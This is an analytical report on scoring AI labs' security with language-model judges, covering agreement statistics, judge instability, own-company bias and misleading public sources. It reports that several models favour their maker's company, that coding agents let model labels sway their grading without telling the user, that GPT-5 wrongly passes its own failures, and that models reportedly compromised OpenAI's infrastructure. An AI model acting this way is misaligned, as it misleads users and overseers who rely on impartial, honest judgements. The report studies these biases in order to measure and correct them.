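The rubric for two-person approval runs from 0 to 3. These scores are ordinal, so a 3 is better than a 2 and a 2 is better than a 1, but the steps between them may not be equal. Adding the scores assumes that they are. Suppose one lab scores 3 and 1 on two controls and another scores 2 and 2. Both total 4, but point values that keep the rubric's order can put either lab ahead. If the step from 2 to 3 does the most to stop thieves, the four scores might be worth 0, 1, 2 and 6 points, and the first lab leads by 7 to 4. If the step from 1 to 2 matters most, they might be worth 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the second lab leads by 10 to 7.

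If one lab scores at least as high as another on every control, and higher on at least one, it ranks higher regardless of the values chosen for the scoring steps and weights. This rule will leave many pairs of labs unranked, particularly where cells have no evidence, but a policymaker can rely on the rankings it does produce.

Colours add another choice, because someone has to decide where each one begins. Suppose a lab's total is red below 50 percent, amber from 50 to 74 and green from 75. Lab B, with its range of 55 to 70 percent, is amber however its cells with no evidence are scored, but Lab A could be any of the three colours. If the makers scored those cells as zero, Lab A would be red and Lab B amber, but moving the lower border to 40 would make both amber. The makers should therefore fix the borders before they see the scores, as they do with the rubric.

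In a risk matrix, the coloured grid many organisations use to plot how likely a risk is against how much damage it would do, the borders between bands can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one band covers risks with a 10 to 50 percent chance of happening and damage of $1 million to $10 million. A 10 percent chance of losing $1 million falls in this band and has an expected cost of $100,000. A 9 percent chance of losing $9 million has an expected cost of $810,000, but it falls in the band below, which has a less alarming colour.

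A heatmap can avoid most of this by colouring only single cells, where each colour corresponds to a written description in the rubric. For a lab's total, a bar from the lowest to the highest possible score would be less misleading. Lab A's bar would run from 40 to 90 and Lab B's from 55 to 70, so a reader could see that they overlap.

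## How well do models' scores agree with experts and with each other?

Nobody appears to have measured how well language models agree with experts when scoring AI labs' security. The closest evidence comes from models that scored other things, such as ethical sourcing, company disclosures, AI policy documents and student essays. It gives a fair idea of which errors to expect, but those errors could be much larger or smaller for security.

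### Why 85 percent agreement can be poor

Suppose a person and a model judge go through the same 100 cells and each decide whether there is public evidence of the control.

| | Model: evidence | Model: no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person: evidence | 10 | 5 |
| Person: no evidence | 10 | 75 |

The model and the person agree on 85 cells, mainly because most cells are empty. A program that answered "no evidence" every time would also agree with the person on 85. The model found evidence in 20 cells, and the person would have marked half of those "no evidence".

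Kappa corrects for this. The person finds evidence in 15 percent of cells and the model in 20 percent. If both answered at random at those rates, they would agree on "evidence" in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 percent of cells and on "no evidence" in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent, or 71 percent in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining 29 points that they actually achieve:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

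A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that always outputs "no evidence" would score 0. The estimate is rough because it uses only 100 cells, and its 95 percent range runs from about 0.25 to 0.7.

Kappa also depends on how many cells are empty. If the person and the model still differed on 15 cells but about half of the grid had evidence, kappa would be about 0.70. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) reports a similar effect with four language models that flagged company filings stating a financial limit set by a lender. Also counting the loan agreements attached to the filings raised the share of flagged filings by about 3 points and barely changed how often the models disagreed. Kappa rose for every pair of models, but AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance agreement, fell for every pair. It therefore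 seems best to publish the four counts in the table along with any coefficient.

Researchers often measure agreement on ordered scores, such as 0 to 3, with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The usual version squares the difference between scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

### *ES-Trace* against two people

*ES-Trace* is a useful comparison because its judge also scored public documents under a written rubric. The researchers scored how strong the evidence in each document was on 20 topics, such as energy use and fair wages. For each pair of document and topic, its five yes-or-no questions were:

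1. Does the document mention the topic at all?
2. Does it say more than that the topic exists or that someone considered it?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it give something that a reader can verify, such as a link or a figure?

To test the judge, the researchers drew 230 of the 1,447 scored pairs. They sampled separately from each type of document and each band of scores, made sure that all 20 topics appeared, and later weighted the results to match the full set. Two of the paper's authors, both PhD students in software engineering, answered the same five questions as the model without seeing its answers. Both scored the same 80 pairs, and they split the other 150.

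| Comparison | Pairs | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 80 | 79% | 0.87 |
| Model with person | 80 | 69% | 0.80 |
| Model with person, weighted to match the full set | 230 | 76% | 0.83 |

On the 80 shared pairs, the model agreed with a person less often than the two people agreed with each other. *ES-Trace* reports that the difference in weighted kappa was not statistically significant. But its 95 percent interval runs from 0.19 in the people's favour to 0.02 in the model's, so 80 pairs are too few to tell whether the model is about as good as a second person or clearly worse.

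*ES-Trace* doesn't report which topics or document types the model and the people disagreed about, which is what a rubric designer would most want to know. Some gaps between their scores were probably large, because the score counts only the yeses before the first no. A document with five yeses scores 5, but changing the second answer to no lowers its score to 1.

The researchers found one mistake when they checked the results by hand. A publisher's page describes two models, StarCoder and StarCoder2, and the judge model credited StarCoder with a passage about StarCoder2's training data. A hurried person could make the same mistake, and the two scores would then agree even though both were wrong. The human scorers also used the same questions as the judge model, so the test can't show whether the questions were good.

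### Sustainability text and policy documents

Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, compared models with better qualified humans. They used 6,000 sentences from a Korean collection of text on corporate sustainability, which experts had already labelled as environmental, social, governance or irrelevant. Three inexpensive models each matched the experts on 79 to 80 percent of sentences, and combining the three raised agreement to 80.2 percent. Their method, TRAE, accepts a label when enough models agree with enough confidence. Otherwise, the models generate arguments for their answers and a stronger model decides. TRAE matched the experts on 82.7 percent of sentences.

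The models agreed less about whether a sentence was relevant (kappas of 0.62 to 0.77) than about its category (0.80 to 0.85). Deciding whether a cell is silent is a similar judgement about relevance, so models may also disagree more about that than about whether to score a cell 2 or 3.

Lee and Kim give examples of errors that could also occur in a security grid. The stronger model labelled a description of a car maintenance system as environmental because it mentioned "eco-driving", although the sentence only described what the product does. It also labelled a company's vision statement as irrelevant because it contained no concrete action, whereas such statements counted as governance under the experts' guidelines. A security rubric likewise has to specify how to score statements such as "we take the protection of our models seriously", because a judge will otherwise apply its own rule.

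All three models agreed and were at least 90 percent confident on 42 percent of the sentences, and their labels matched the experts' on 94.6 percent of those. Lowering the required confidence for the category to 70 percent raised coverage to 82 percent of the sentences but reduced agreement with the experts to 86.9 percent. Lee and Kim report about 99 percent accuracy when experts settle the uncertain sentences. That figure is high mostly because accuracy is measured against the experts' own labels, so every sentence they settle counts as correct. If the models label 42 percent of the sentences with 94.6 percent accuracy and experts label the rest, the total is already about 98 percent.

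*DelistBench* (2026), which tests how well models complete a database of corporate events, shows how much disagreement a "can't tell" option can cause. OpenAI's Codex agent and human analysts both checked the evidence behind 200 of the models' answers and marked it as pass, fail or unverifiable. They agreed on 156, or 78 percent. Where both gave a pass or a fail, they agreed on 143 of 160, or 89 percent. In 27 of the 44 disagreements, only one side marked the evidence unverifiable, and in 24 of those it was Codex. A pipeline whose judge chose "can't tell" this readily would leave more cells grey than a person would.

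*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), the study closest in subject, had less encouraging results. It used language models to score how similar AI safety policy documents were on topics such as transparency. The models' scores differed from the human consensus by an average of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale, although the human scorers mostly agreed with each other. The paper suggests that the prompts lacked examples or a sufficiently detailed rubric, so a better prompt might have closed much of the gap.

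*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports higher kappas, 0.78 to 0.82, between model judges and people, but those judges scored chatbots' answers to test questions, not company documents. The paper also presents a coloured grid of nine AI companies that looks a lot like a compliance heatmap, so someone could easily cite the kappas as evidence of agreement on compliance scores.

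### Reruns, prompts and new versions

A model's verdicts can also change when the same evaluation is repeated. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide which of two models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts, then ran the same setup twice more on the same day. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2 percent of the verdicts (win, tie or loss) differed between any two runs. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

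If a heatmap behaved like this, a fifth of its cells would change colour on a rerun while the labs' totals looked steady. That would be a serious fault, because readers look at single cells. The unstable verdicts were mostly the close ones. On a rerun, 43 percent of ties changed, compared with about 5 percent of the clearest verdicts, so running a judge several times can identify borderline cells with fairly little compute.

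In *ES-Trace*, by contrast, reruns reproduced the original scores. Specific yes-or-no questions may leave less room for variation than asking which of two answers is better, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller models scored the same answers 50 times, and 23 to 42 percent of the variation in their scores was measurement error.

Changing the prompt can alter the results more than rerunning it does. When Yorke asked for the verdict without any reasoning, and also dropped some other instructions, 41.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the original setup. Only 5.6 percent of the shorter prompt's verdicts changed on a rerun, far fewer than with the original prompt. Someone choosing a prompt for its consistency would have picked the shorter one, even though it produced far more ties. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that the prompt's format moved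 one judge's scores by more than 5 points, but the size of the effect varied with the judge and the model it was scoring.

Replacing the judge with another company's model also changes many verdicts. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1, 38.3 percent of verdicts changed with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 35.0 percent changed with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yorke's reruns of GPT-4.1 agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76, while the three models agreed with one another at only 0.44 to 0.55.

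Even a new version of the same model can be stricter or more lenient than the previous one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest model scored essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because taking 100 points off every essay would leave it unchanged. Scores shifted with all five version changes tested. The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6, which lowered the average score by 133 points.

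A yearly heatmap with an updated judge could therefore show every lab's security getting worse when only the judge had changed. Sunkavalli tested a simple remedy, scoring the same fixed essays with the old and new versions. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but the smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100. Averaging repeated scores doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a judge's scores more stable without making an overly strict judge less strict.

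### What a majority vote adds

Many pipelines use several judges and take the majority answer, as Mamirov and colleagues did. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 percent of cells.

If three models are each right in 80 percent of cells and their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cells (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4 percent (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right in about 90 percent.

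If half of each judge's errors are shared by all three, then all three are wrong together in 10 percent of cells. In the other 90 percent, each judge has a separate 1 in 9 chance of being wrong, and the majority is right 96.6 percent of the time. Overall, the majority is right in 0.9 × 96.6 ≈ 87 percent of cells. If the judges share all their errors, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

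| Errors that all three judges share | Majority is right | Cells where all three agree | Unanimous cells that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Half | 87% | 73% | 14% |
| All | 80% | 100% | 20% |

When the judges share half of their errors, the vote's accuracy falls by only 3 points, but the judges agree more often and their unanimous answers are wrong about nine times as often. Any pipeline that sends only the disagreements to a person will miss these unanimous errors.

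Language models used as judges seem to share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first. It counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the judges had had the same error rates but erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

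Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.39, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At the same correlation, three judges would be worth about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more judges would never raise that above about 2.6. The correlation could be lower for security documents, particularly with a precise rubric, but the people making a heatmap would have to measure it.

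### Errors that happen before the scoring

A judge can interpret a passage correctly and still give the wrong score if the search missed a better page or one of the pipeline's rules discarded the evidence. Several judges working from the same material will then agree on the wrong score.

Gun traced such errors in detail. The pipeline covered 15,600 annual reports by US companies, and its four models read the same selected passages, typically about 12 percent of each document. All four gave the same answer for 89 percent of the filings. Gun then had more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of 420 filings in full and settled their disagreements by hand. About 5 percent of the unanimous "no" answers turned out to be wrong. An estimated one in eight of the filings that did state a limit had been flagged by none of the four models. Gun's sample contained 16 of these shared misses:

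| What went wrong | Misses |
|---|---|
| The passage was outside the text that the pipeline selected | 5 |
| The prompt did not ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The limit was a formula, and the pipeline counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| A quotation check threw out a correct answer | 1 |

Only the five in the top row are retrieval errors. The other eleven came from the instructions and rules around the models, and none of the 16 was a case of all four models overlooking a clause that they had been given and that the prompt asked for. The last error is a problem for security pipelines because it came from checking quotations against the source, which is otherwise good practice. The quoted sentence ran across a page break, and all four models sensibly left out the page number and header, so their quotations no longer matched the file.

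Rules about what counts can change results greatly. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) took one model's stored answers about economic shocks in company filings and varied only which sections and labels counted. The share of filings with a recent or current shock went from 34 to 89 percent. In *ES-Trace*, IBM's two Granite models rose from joint ninth to joint second among 26 models when the researchers added third-party documents cited on the models' own pages.

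A heatmap's makers therefore need to test scoring and retrieval separately. To test scoring, they can give a person and the judge the same passages and compare the scores. To test retrieval, they can have a person search from scratch for a sample of cells, including some where the pipeline found no evidence, and count what the pipeline missed. The Transparency Index team tested retrieval when it compared its own searches with its agent's. If a pipeline finds 70 percent of the relevant disclosures and scores 90 percent of those correctly, it finds and correctly scores only 63 percent of all relevant disclosures, but a test of scoring alone would show 90 percent.

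### What a scorer should publish

The *LLJ Cards* checklist has 45 questions, covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final pipeline and its evaluation. It warns that people often assume a judge validated on one task will work on another. Some questions cover details that papers tend to leave out, such as which other models and prompts the makers tried, how well they performed, and when the makers decided to stop adjusting. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the published agreement came from a typical prompt or the best of many.

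The checklist recommends a test set that mixes randomly chosen cases with deliberately hard ones. For a security heatmap, the hard cases would include promises that read like statements of fact, passages about customers' data, and documents that describe two models at once. The heatmap's makers should report results for the hard and random cases separately, because the combined results wouldn't represent the grid as a whole.

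Applied to a security heatmap, the checklist and the studies above suggest publishing at least:

- the counts behind every agreement figure, separately for each indicator
- how well two people agreed on the same cells, and what they know about security
- the share of known disclosures that the search found
- how many cells changed when the makers ran the same pipeline again, and when they reworded the prompt
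- the scores that the old and new judges gave to a fixed set of cells, whenever the judge changes
- each judge's own scores, with its version and maker, since a model may favour the company that built it

Two people could independently score a sample of 100 cells from a grid of ten labs and 43 controls in only about 17 person-hours, at five minutes per cell. They should include more cells with evidence than a random draw would contain, then weight the results as *ES-Trace* did, because a random sample from a mostly empty grid would contain too few coloured cells to reveal much about them.

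*LLJ Cards* also asks what harm wrong results could do. In a security grid, a lab could lose customers if its score is too low, while a regulator could decide the lab needs no inspection if its score is too high. A single agreement figure gives both errors equal weight, so the grid's makers should also publish how often the judge scored higher than the human scorers and how often it scored lower.

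## Do models score their own makers more kindly?

Many of the strongest model judges come from companies that a security heatmap would rank. If Claude scores the grid, it scores Anthropic, the lab that made it, and a lab that came second to Anthropic could fairly complain. Researchers have measured own-company bias in several tasks since 2025, with mixed results, but none of those tasks is quite the same as scoring a security control.

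### Bad news about the maker

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Most of the stories came from the New York Times or from popular links on Hacker News, a technology forum. One was about xAI's Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before it answered a question about Israel and Gaza, and another was about a customer who waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a bill. The 25 prompts included questions about whether a story was accurate, how it reflected on the company's chief executive, and whether the user should boycott the company. Other models then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company.

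The resulting partiality score measures how much more favourably a model discusses its own company than other companies, after adjusting for the model's general tone and for how favourably models in general respond to each story. The score is a fraction of the rating scale's full range, so 0 means no difference, and 1 means entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the others. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.183, or about 0.7 points on the five-point scale.

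| Company | Partiality, all three models | Most partial model | Least partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | Grok 4.20, +0.183 | Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1, +0.130 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | DeepSeek V3.2, +0.133 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, +0.048 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | Claude Sonnet 4, +0.057 | Claude Opus 4.7, +0.037 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | gpt-oss-120b, +0.047 | GPT-5.5, +0.031 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | Qwen3 235B, +0.015 | Qwen3.6 Flash, −0.003 |
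| Meta | −0.003 | Llama 4 Maverick, +0.017 | Llama 3 70B, −0.026 |
| Google | −0.011 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.000 | Gemma 4 31B, −0.025 |

All twelve models from the top four companies had 95 percent intervals entirely above zero. Llama 4 Maverick came next, but its interval runs from −0.006 to +0.039, so it may have no bias. At each of the top four companies, the newest models were the least biased. Finke and Casper can't tell whether this means the problem is fading or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

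A keyword search found doubts about whether a news story was genuine in 22 percent of Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic, but in only 9 percent of their answers about other companies. News reports are among the few public sources that can show a control is missing, so a model used as a judge could exclude evidence that would lower its own maker's score if it dismisses reports about that maker more readily.

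### A name that should make no difference

News stories about different companies differ in many ways. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Value Leakage* by changing only the company's name. They showed models a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, arguing that such models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The post ended by tagging one of six AI companies. They asked how likely language models are to lead to AGI by 2035 at any company, so the tag shouldn't affect the answer. Each of six models answered 1,000 times for each company with each of three wordings.

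Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percentage points higher when the post tagged Anthropic than when it tagged another company. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar gap, and Opus 4.6 had a much smaller one that came almost entirely from one wording. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google, though this too depended heavily on the wording. The pattern was the same when the user mentioned investing in one of the companies and asked whether the AI bubble would pop. Betley and colleagues warn that they developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its rivals.

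The two GPT models' neutrality didn't extend to every task. In another test, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them at random to two Claude and two GPT models, so a fair grader would have picked each label 25 percent of the time. On a set of everyday questions, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, preferred the label "gpt-4o" to "claude-opus-3", and Anthropic's Claude Code had the opposite preference. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked "claude-opus-3" 37 percent of the time and "gpt-4o" 26 percent, while Codex showed no such preference. Neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced its choices.

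The newest model in these own-company tests is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. In the test, a user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one at another company, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Fable cited it in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of moving when the offer came from Anthropic. A model that picks out quotations for a heatmap could be biased in the same way, and the judge that scores those quotations would not be given the ones it left out.

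In an earlier study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models match company names with good and bad words. When the instructions told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, 98 percent of its choices favoured OpenAI over Google. When they told it that it was a competitor's model, only 10 percent did. The preference followed the identity the model was given, and through OpenAI's programming interface GPT-4o didn't prefer its own name until the instructions gave it an identity.

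The effect shrank in a more realistic task. GPT-4o, when told that it was ChatGPT, rated a proposal for security software 5.74 out of 7 if GPT powered the software and 5.62 if Gemini did. Lehr and colleagues also tried telling the models to be neutral, which barely helped. Not telling a judge which model it is would make sense, but may no longer be enough, since recent Claude models sometimes mention unprompted that they work for Anthropic.

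Anthropic tests newer models for a related bias, towards text attributed to Claude. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes such a test, and *Section 4b*, an online summary, puts the bias of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more bias. These results are reassuring about the stronger models, but the test doesn't measure whether they favour Anthropic when scoring its security.

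### How close is this to scoring a control?

Most of these tasks leave a model far more freedom than a rubric does. Applying a rubric can mean checking whether a passage about model weights mentions a second approver, while estimating the probability of AGI by 2035 has no right answer that anyone can look up.

The nearest match is a side test by Finke and Casper, in which models from the same seven companies rated answers using a written rubric, knowing which company each story was about. Their ratings showed no detectable own-company bias. For judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, the upper ends of the intervals for this bias were 0.013 and 0.017, well below the partiality those companies' models showed when writing answers. But the judges rated how favourable an answer was, and a high rating didn't benefit the company, whereas a high score in a heatmap would directly help the judge's maker.

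A rubric doesn't guarantee fairness either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a given test. Most judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. On the code tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, even though 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. High overall accuracy can therefore hide a strong bias in the few verdicts that are wrong.

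That study is about text a judge wrote itself, not documents about its maker. But the two may overlap, because labs can use their own models to write such documents. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment".

If the bias in the news test carried over in full to a rubric scored from 0 to 3, Anthropic's 0.047 would become about 0.14 points per cell, equivalent to scoring one in seven of Anthropic's cells a point too high. For xAI, nearly half the cells would be a point too high. Clear criteria would probably make the real effect smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it.

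### Hiding the name

The simplest remedy is to have a program replace the names of companies, products and policies with neutral labels before a judge sees a passage, because asking the judge to ignore names is unreliable. When Betley and colleagues told their agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment, Claude Code's label bias disappeared but Codex's didn't. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

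Masked text may still reveal the company. A reference to a "Responsible Scaling Policy" points to Anthropic, and a model may have seen the whole document in training. Researchers can check for this by asking the judge model to guess the company behind each masked passage. The masking has failed if the model guesses correctly much more often than chance.

A judge may not need to identify a company to favour it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight medical answers without knowing who wrote them. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. A rubric barely changed the models' preference for their own answers. Familiar writing may be part of the reason. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and that adjusting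 for this reduced the measured preference by 61 percent.

Masking names also removes information that other steps need. Someone has to know who published a document before grading it as evidence, and which company it describes before putting it in the right column. So it seems best to hide names only at the scoring step.

Swapping lab names can measure how much the name affects the judge's scores. The people building the heatmap could write, say, 100 fictional passages about security controls and have the judge score each one several times, changing only the lab's name. Any consistent difference in scores would be due to the name. This test is easy to run and much closer to the real task than the published tests, but it can't detect whether the judge prefers its maker's style or tends to select evidence that favors its maker.

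### Leaving out the maker's model

The people building a heatmap could instead bar each model from scoring the lab that made it. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but different panels then score different labs. Suppose one of three judges is 0.3 points stricter than the other two with every lab. If that judge can't score its own maker, the maker's average will be 0.1 points higher than that of a lab with the same evidence that all three judges score. The published tests also suggest that barring Google's model from scoring Google might remove a judge that is slightly harsh on Google.

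The rule has to cover searching and quoting as well as scoring. The Transparency Index's search agent, for instance, was built on Claude, and Anthropic was one of the companies it researched.

Using only judges from companies outside the grid would let the same panel score every lab. But those judges might be less capable, and they may not be fully independent. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data or on other models' outputs.

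### Mixing makers

Using judges from several companies reduces the effect of one judge's favouritism. If one judge in three adds 0.3 points to its maker's scores, the average rises by only 0.1. The median often won't change, but when the other two judges give a 2 and a 3, the score from the maker's own model determines the median.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The judges' quality mattered more than their diversity. A mixed panel is also unfair to labs without a model on it, since only labs with one can benefit from its bias.

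### Estimating the bias from a grid

If every judge scores every lab, one can try to measure the bias and subtract it. The example below has four fictional labs, P, Q, R and S, and the first three each make a judge. The numbers are average scores, on a scale of 0 to 3, across the same set of indicators.

| | Lab P | Lab Q | Lab R | Lab S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab P's judge | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
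| Lab Q's judge | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lab R's judge | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Reading along the rows is misleading because it mixes favouritism with real differences between the labs. By that reading, Lab P's judge, which gives its maker 2.3 and the other labs an average of 1.2, seems to show strong favouritism, and Lab R's judge almost none. But all three judges put Lab P first, so its evidence may simply be better. Awuni and colleagues found the same problem in a real grid of four model families, where the judges compared pairs of answers. Along the rows, Alibaba's Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked unbiased. When they compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points.

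So the comparison should run down the columns, after a correction for strictness. (The pairwise design didn't need one, because every judge had the same number of wins to hand out.) Lab S has no judge of its own, so its scores can show how strict each judge is. Subtracting each judge's score for Lab S from the rest of its row gives:

| | Lab P | Lab Q | Lab R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab P's judge | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
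| Lab Q's judge | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Lab R's judge | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The judge models from Lab P and Lab R each score their own maker 0.3 points higher than the other two judges do. Lab Q's judge shows no such bias. Subtracting 0.3 from each of those two scores before averaging could correct for this.

The method only finds differences between judges. If all three favoured famous labs, the grid would not show it. This is a realistic worry because both coding agents preferred answers labelled with more capable models. A difference also isn't necessarily a bias. Lab R's judge may interpret its maker's jargon more accurately than the others do, and so be right to give a higher score. People could check this by scoring a sample of the cells without seeing the judges' answers. Awuni and colleagues did something similar, and the family preference remained after they allowed for the human verdicts.

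The estimate is also noisy. If each average covers 40 indicators and single scores have independent random errors of about 0.6 points, the 95 percent range around each estimated bias is about 0.3 points either way. A grid of this size could therefore easily miss a bias as large as the two in the example.

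## How can the public record mislead a model that reads it?

A model judge that reads every page correctly and favours no company could still get many scores wrong, because some of the pages are wrong. Labs sometimes claim more than they can show, and old copies of their policies stay online after the policies change. Other people and programs summarise these documents, sometimes carelessly, and someone could publish a false page on purpose.

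### Claims without support

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced that their most capable models might be able to help people make biological weapons. Because someone who stole such a model's weights could remove its safeguards, the companies also had to say how well they protected the weights. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared these statements with the support for them. Anthropic published a list of selected measures, while the other three offered much less.

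| Company | Claim about its security | Support, according to AI Lab Watch | AI Lab Watch's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its measures are "aligned with RAND SL2" | None | Credible, but too weak for such a model |
| OpenAI | It has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Nothing substantive, and no mention of which attackers it can stop | Slightly above SL2 |
| xAI | Its standards are enough to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | None | "Very implausible" |

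A judge that reads these claims accurately but doesn't ask for evidence will rate xAI's highest. Crime syndicates are non-state actors, and RAND doesn't expect a lab below SL3 to stop them. AI Lab Watch believed that xAI's security was nowhere near that good. It argued that few technology companies are that secure, that even Google doesn't claim to be, and that xAI had given no evidence that it was an exception. It also pointed out that news broke the same day that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations with its chatbot Grok. The leak is weak evidence about the security of model weights, which xAI may store quite differently, but the general argument is persuasive.

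xAI's framework still contained the claim in December 2025. OpenAI's statement looks less reassuring now that the company has reported that its own models compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

Google DeepMind's claim has a smaller problem. The claim comes from a sentence in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that calls SL2 the level "required" under the company's safety framework. But when Google DeepMind (2025) announced that version of the framework, it called the security levels "recommendations". A judge that read only the model card would record a firmer promise than the company had made. AI Lab Watch would also mislead a judge that read nothing else, because it says the company "has implemented" SL2, which is stronger than "aligned with".

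These three claims get the same evidence grade because each is a company's statement about itself. The grid could add a second mark for statements with checkable detail, such as the name of a measure, the systems it covers or the person who tested it. OpenAI's older description of AccessManager, its tool for managing access to weights, would qualify, but the phrase "sufficiently minimized" would not. The heatmap's makers can also ask the lab for a supporting document before publishing a claim that lacks such detail.

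### Outdated versions

In May 2025, Anthropic had to meet ASL-3, a security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, for Claude Opus 4. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic narrowed the standard just before that. The new version left out insiders who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". Anthropic still described itself as highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups.

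AI Lab Watch called the exclusion dubious. It probably covers many employees, and an outside attacker can often hack one of them, so a lab that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. AI Lab Watch also guessed that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard. The two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data that Anthropic reported for the same model would still hinder insiders. But RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, so the exclusion matters to anyone who compares the two standards. A judge that found an older copy of the policy would miss the exclusion.

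Anthropic then rewrote the policy in 2026. The 2025 text said that the next standard, ASL-4, "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". The 2026 commitments are much weaker, so a judge working from the 2025 text would give Anthropic too much credit. The heatmap's makers still need the old documents, though, because the new policy promises in places to maintain existing protections that readers can identify only from the earlier texts.

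Google DeepMind also revises its framework often. Its *Frontier safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The claim about SL2 dates from the second version. The fourth version recommends Security Level 2+ for misuse, so the claim no longer shows that the company meets its own recommendation.

Each record should show which version a quotation comes from and whether that version was in force on the cut-off date. A new promise should replace an old one. But a statement that a control is in place can stay true for years without the lab repeating it, so it seems fairest to keep its score and show the date in the cell, unless a newer document contradicts it.

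### Copied errors

Many pages about labs summarise other pages, and language models now write some of these summaries. One example is *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a page on Longterm Wiki, an openly experimental wiki about AI risk. Language models write the wiki and estimate many of its figures, so a percentage without a citation may be a guess. The page's summary of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* has the right overall average and top score, but several other entries are wrong.

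| | Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | The study |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the study | Future of Life Institute | Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford |
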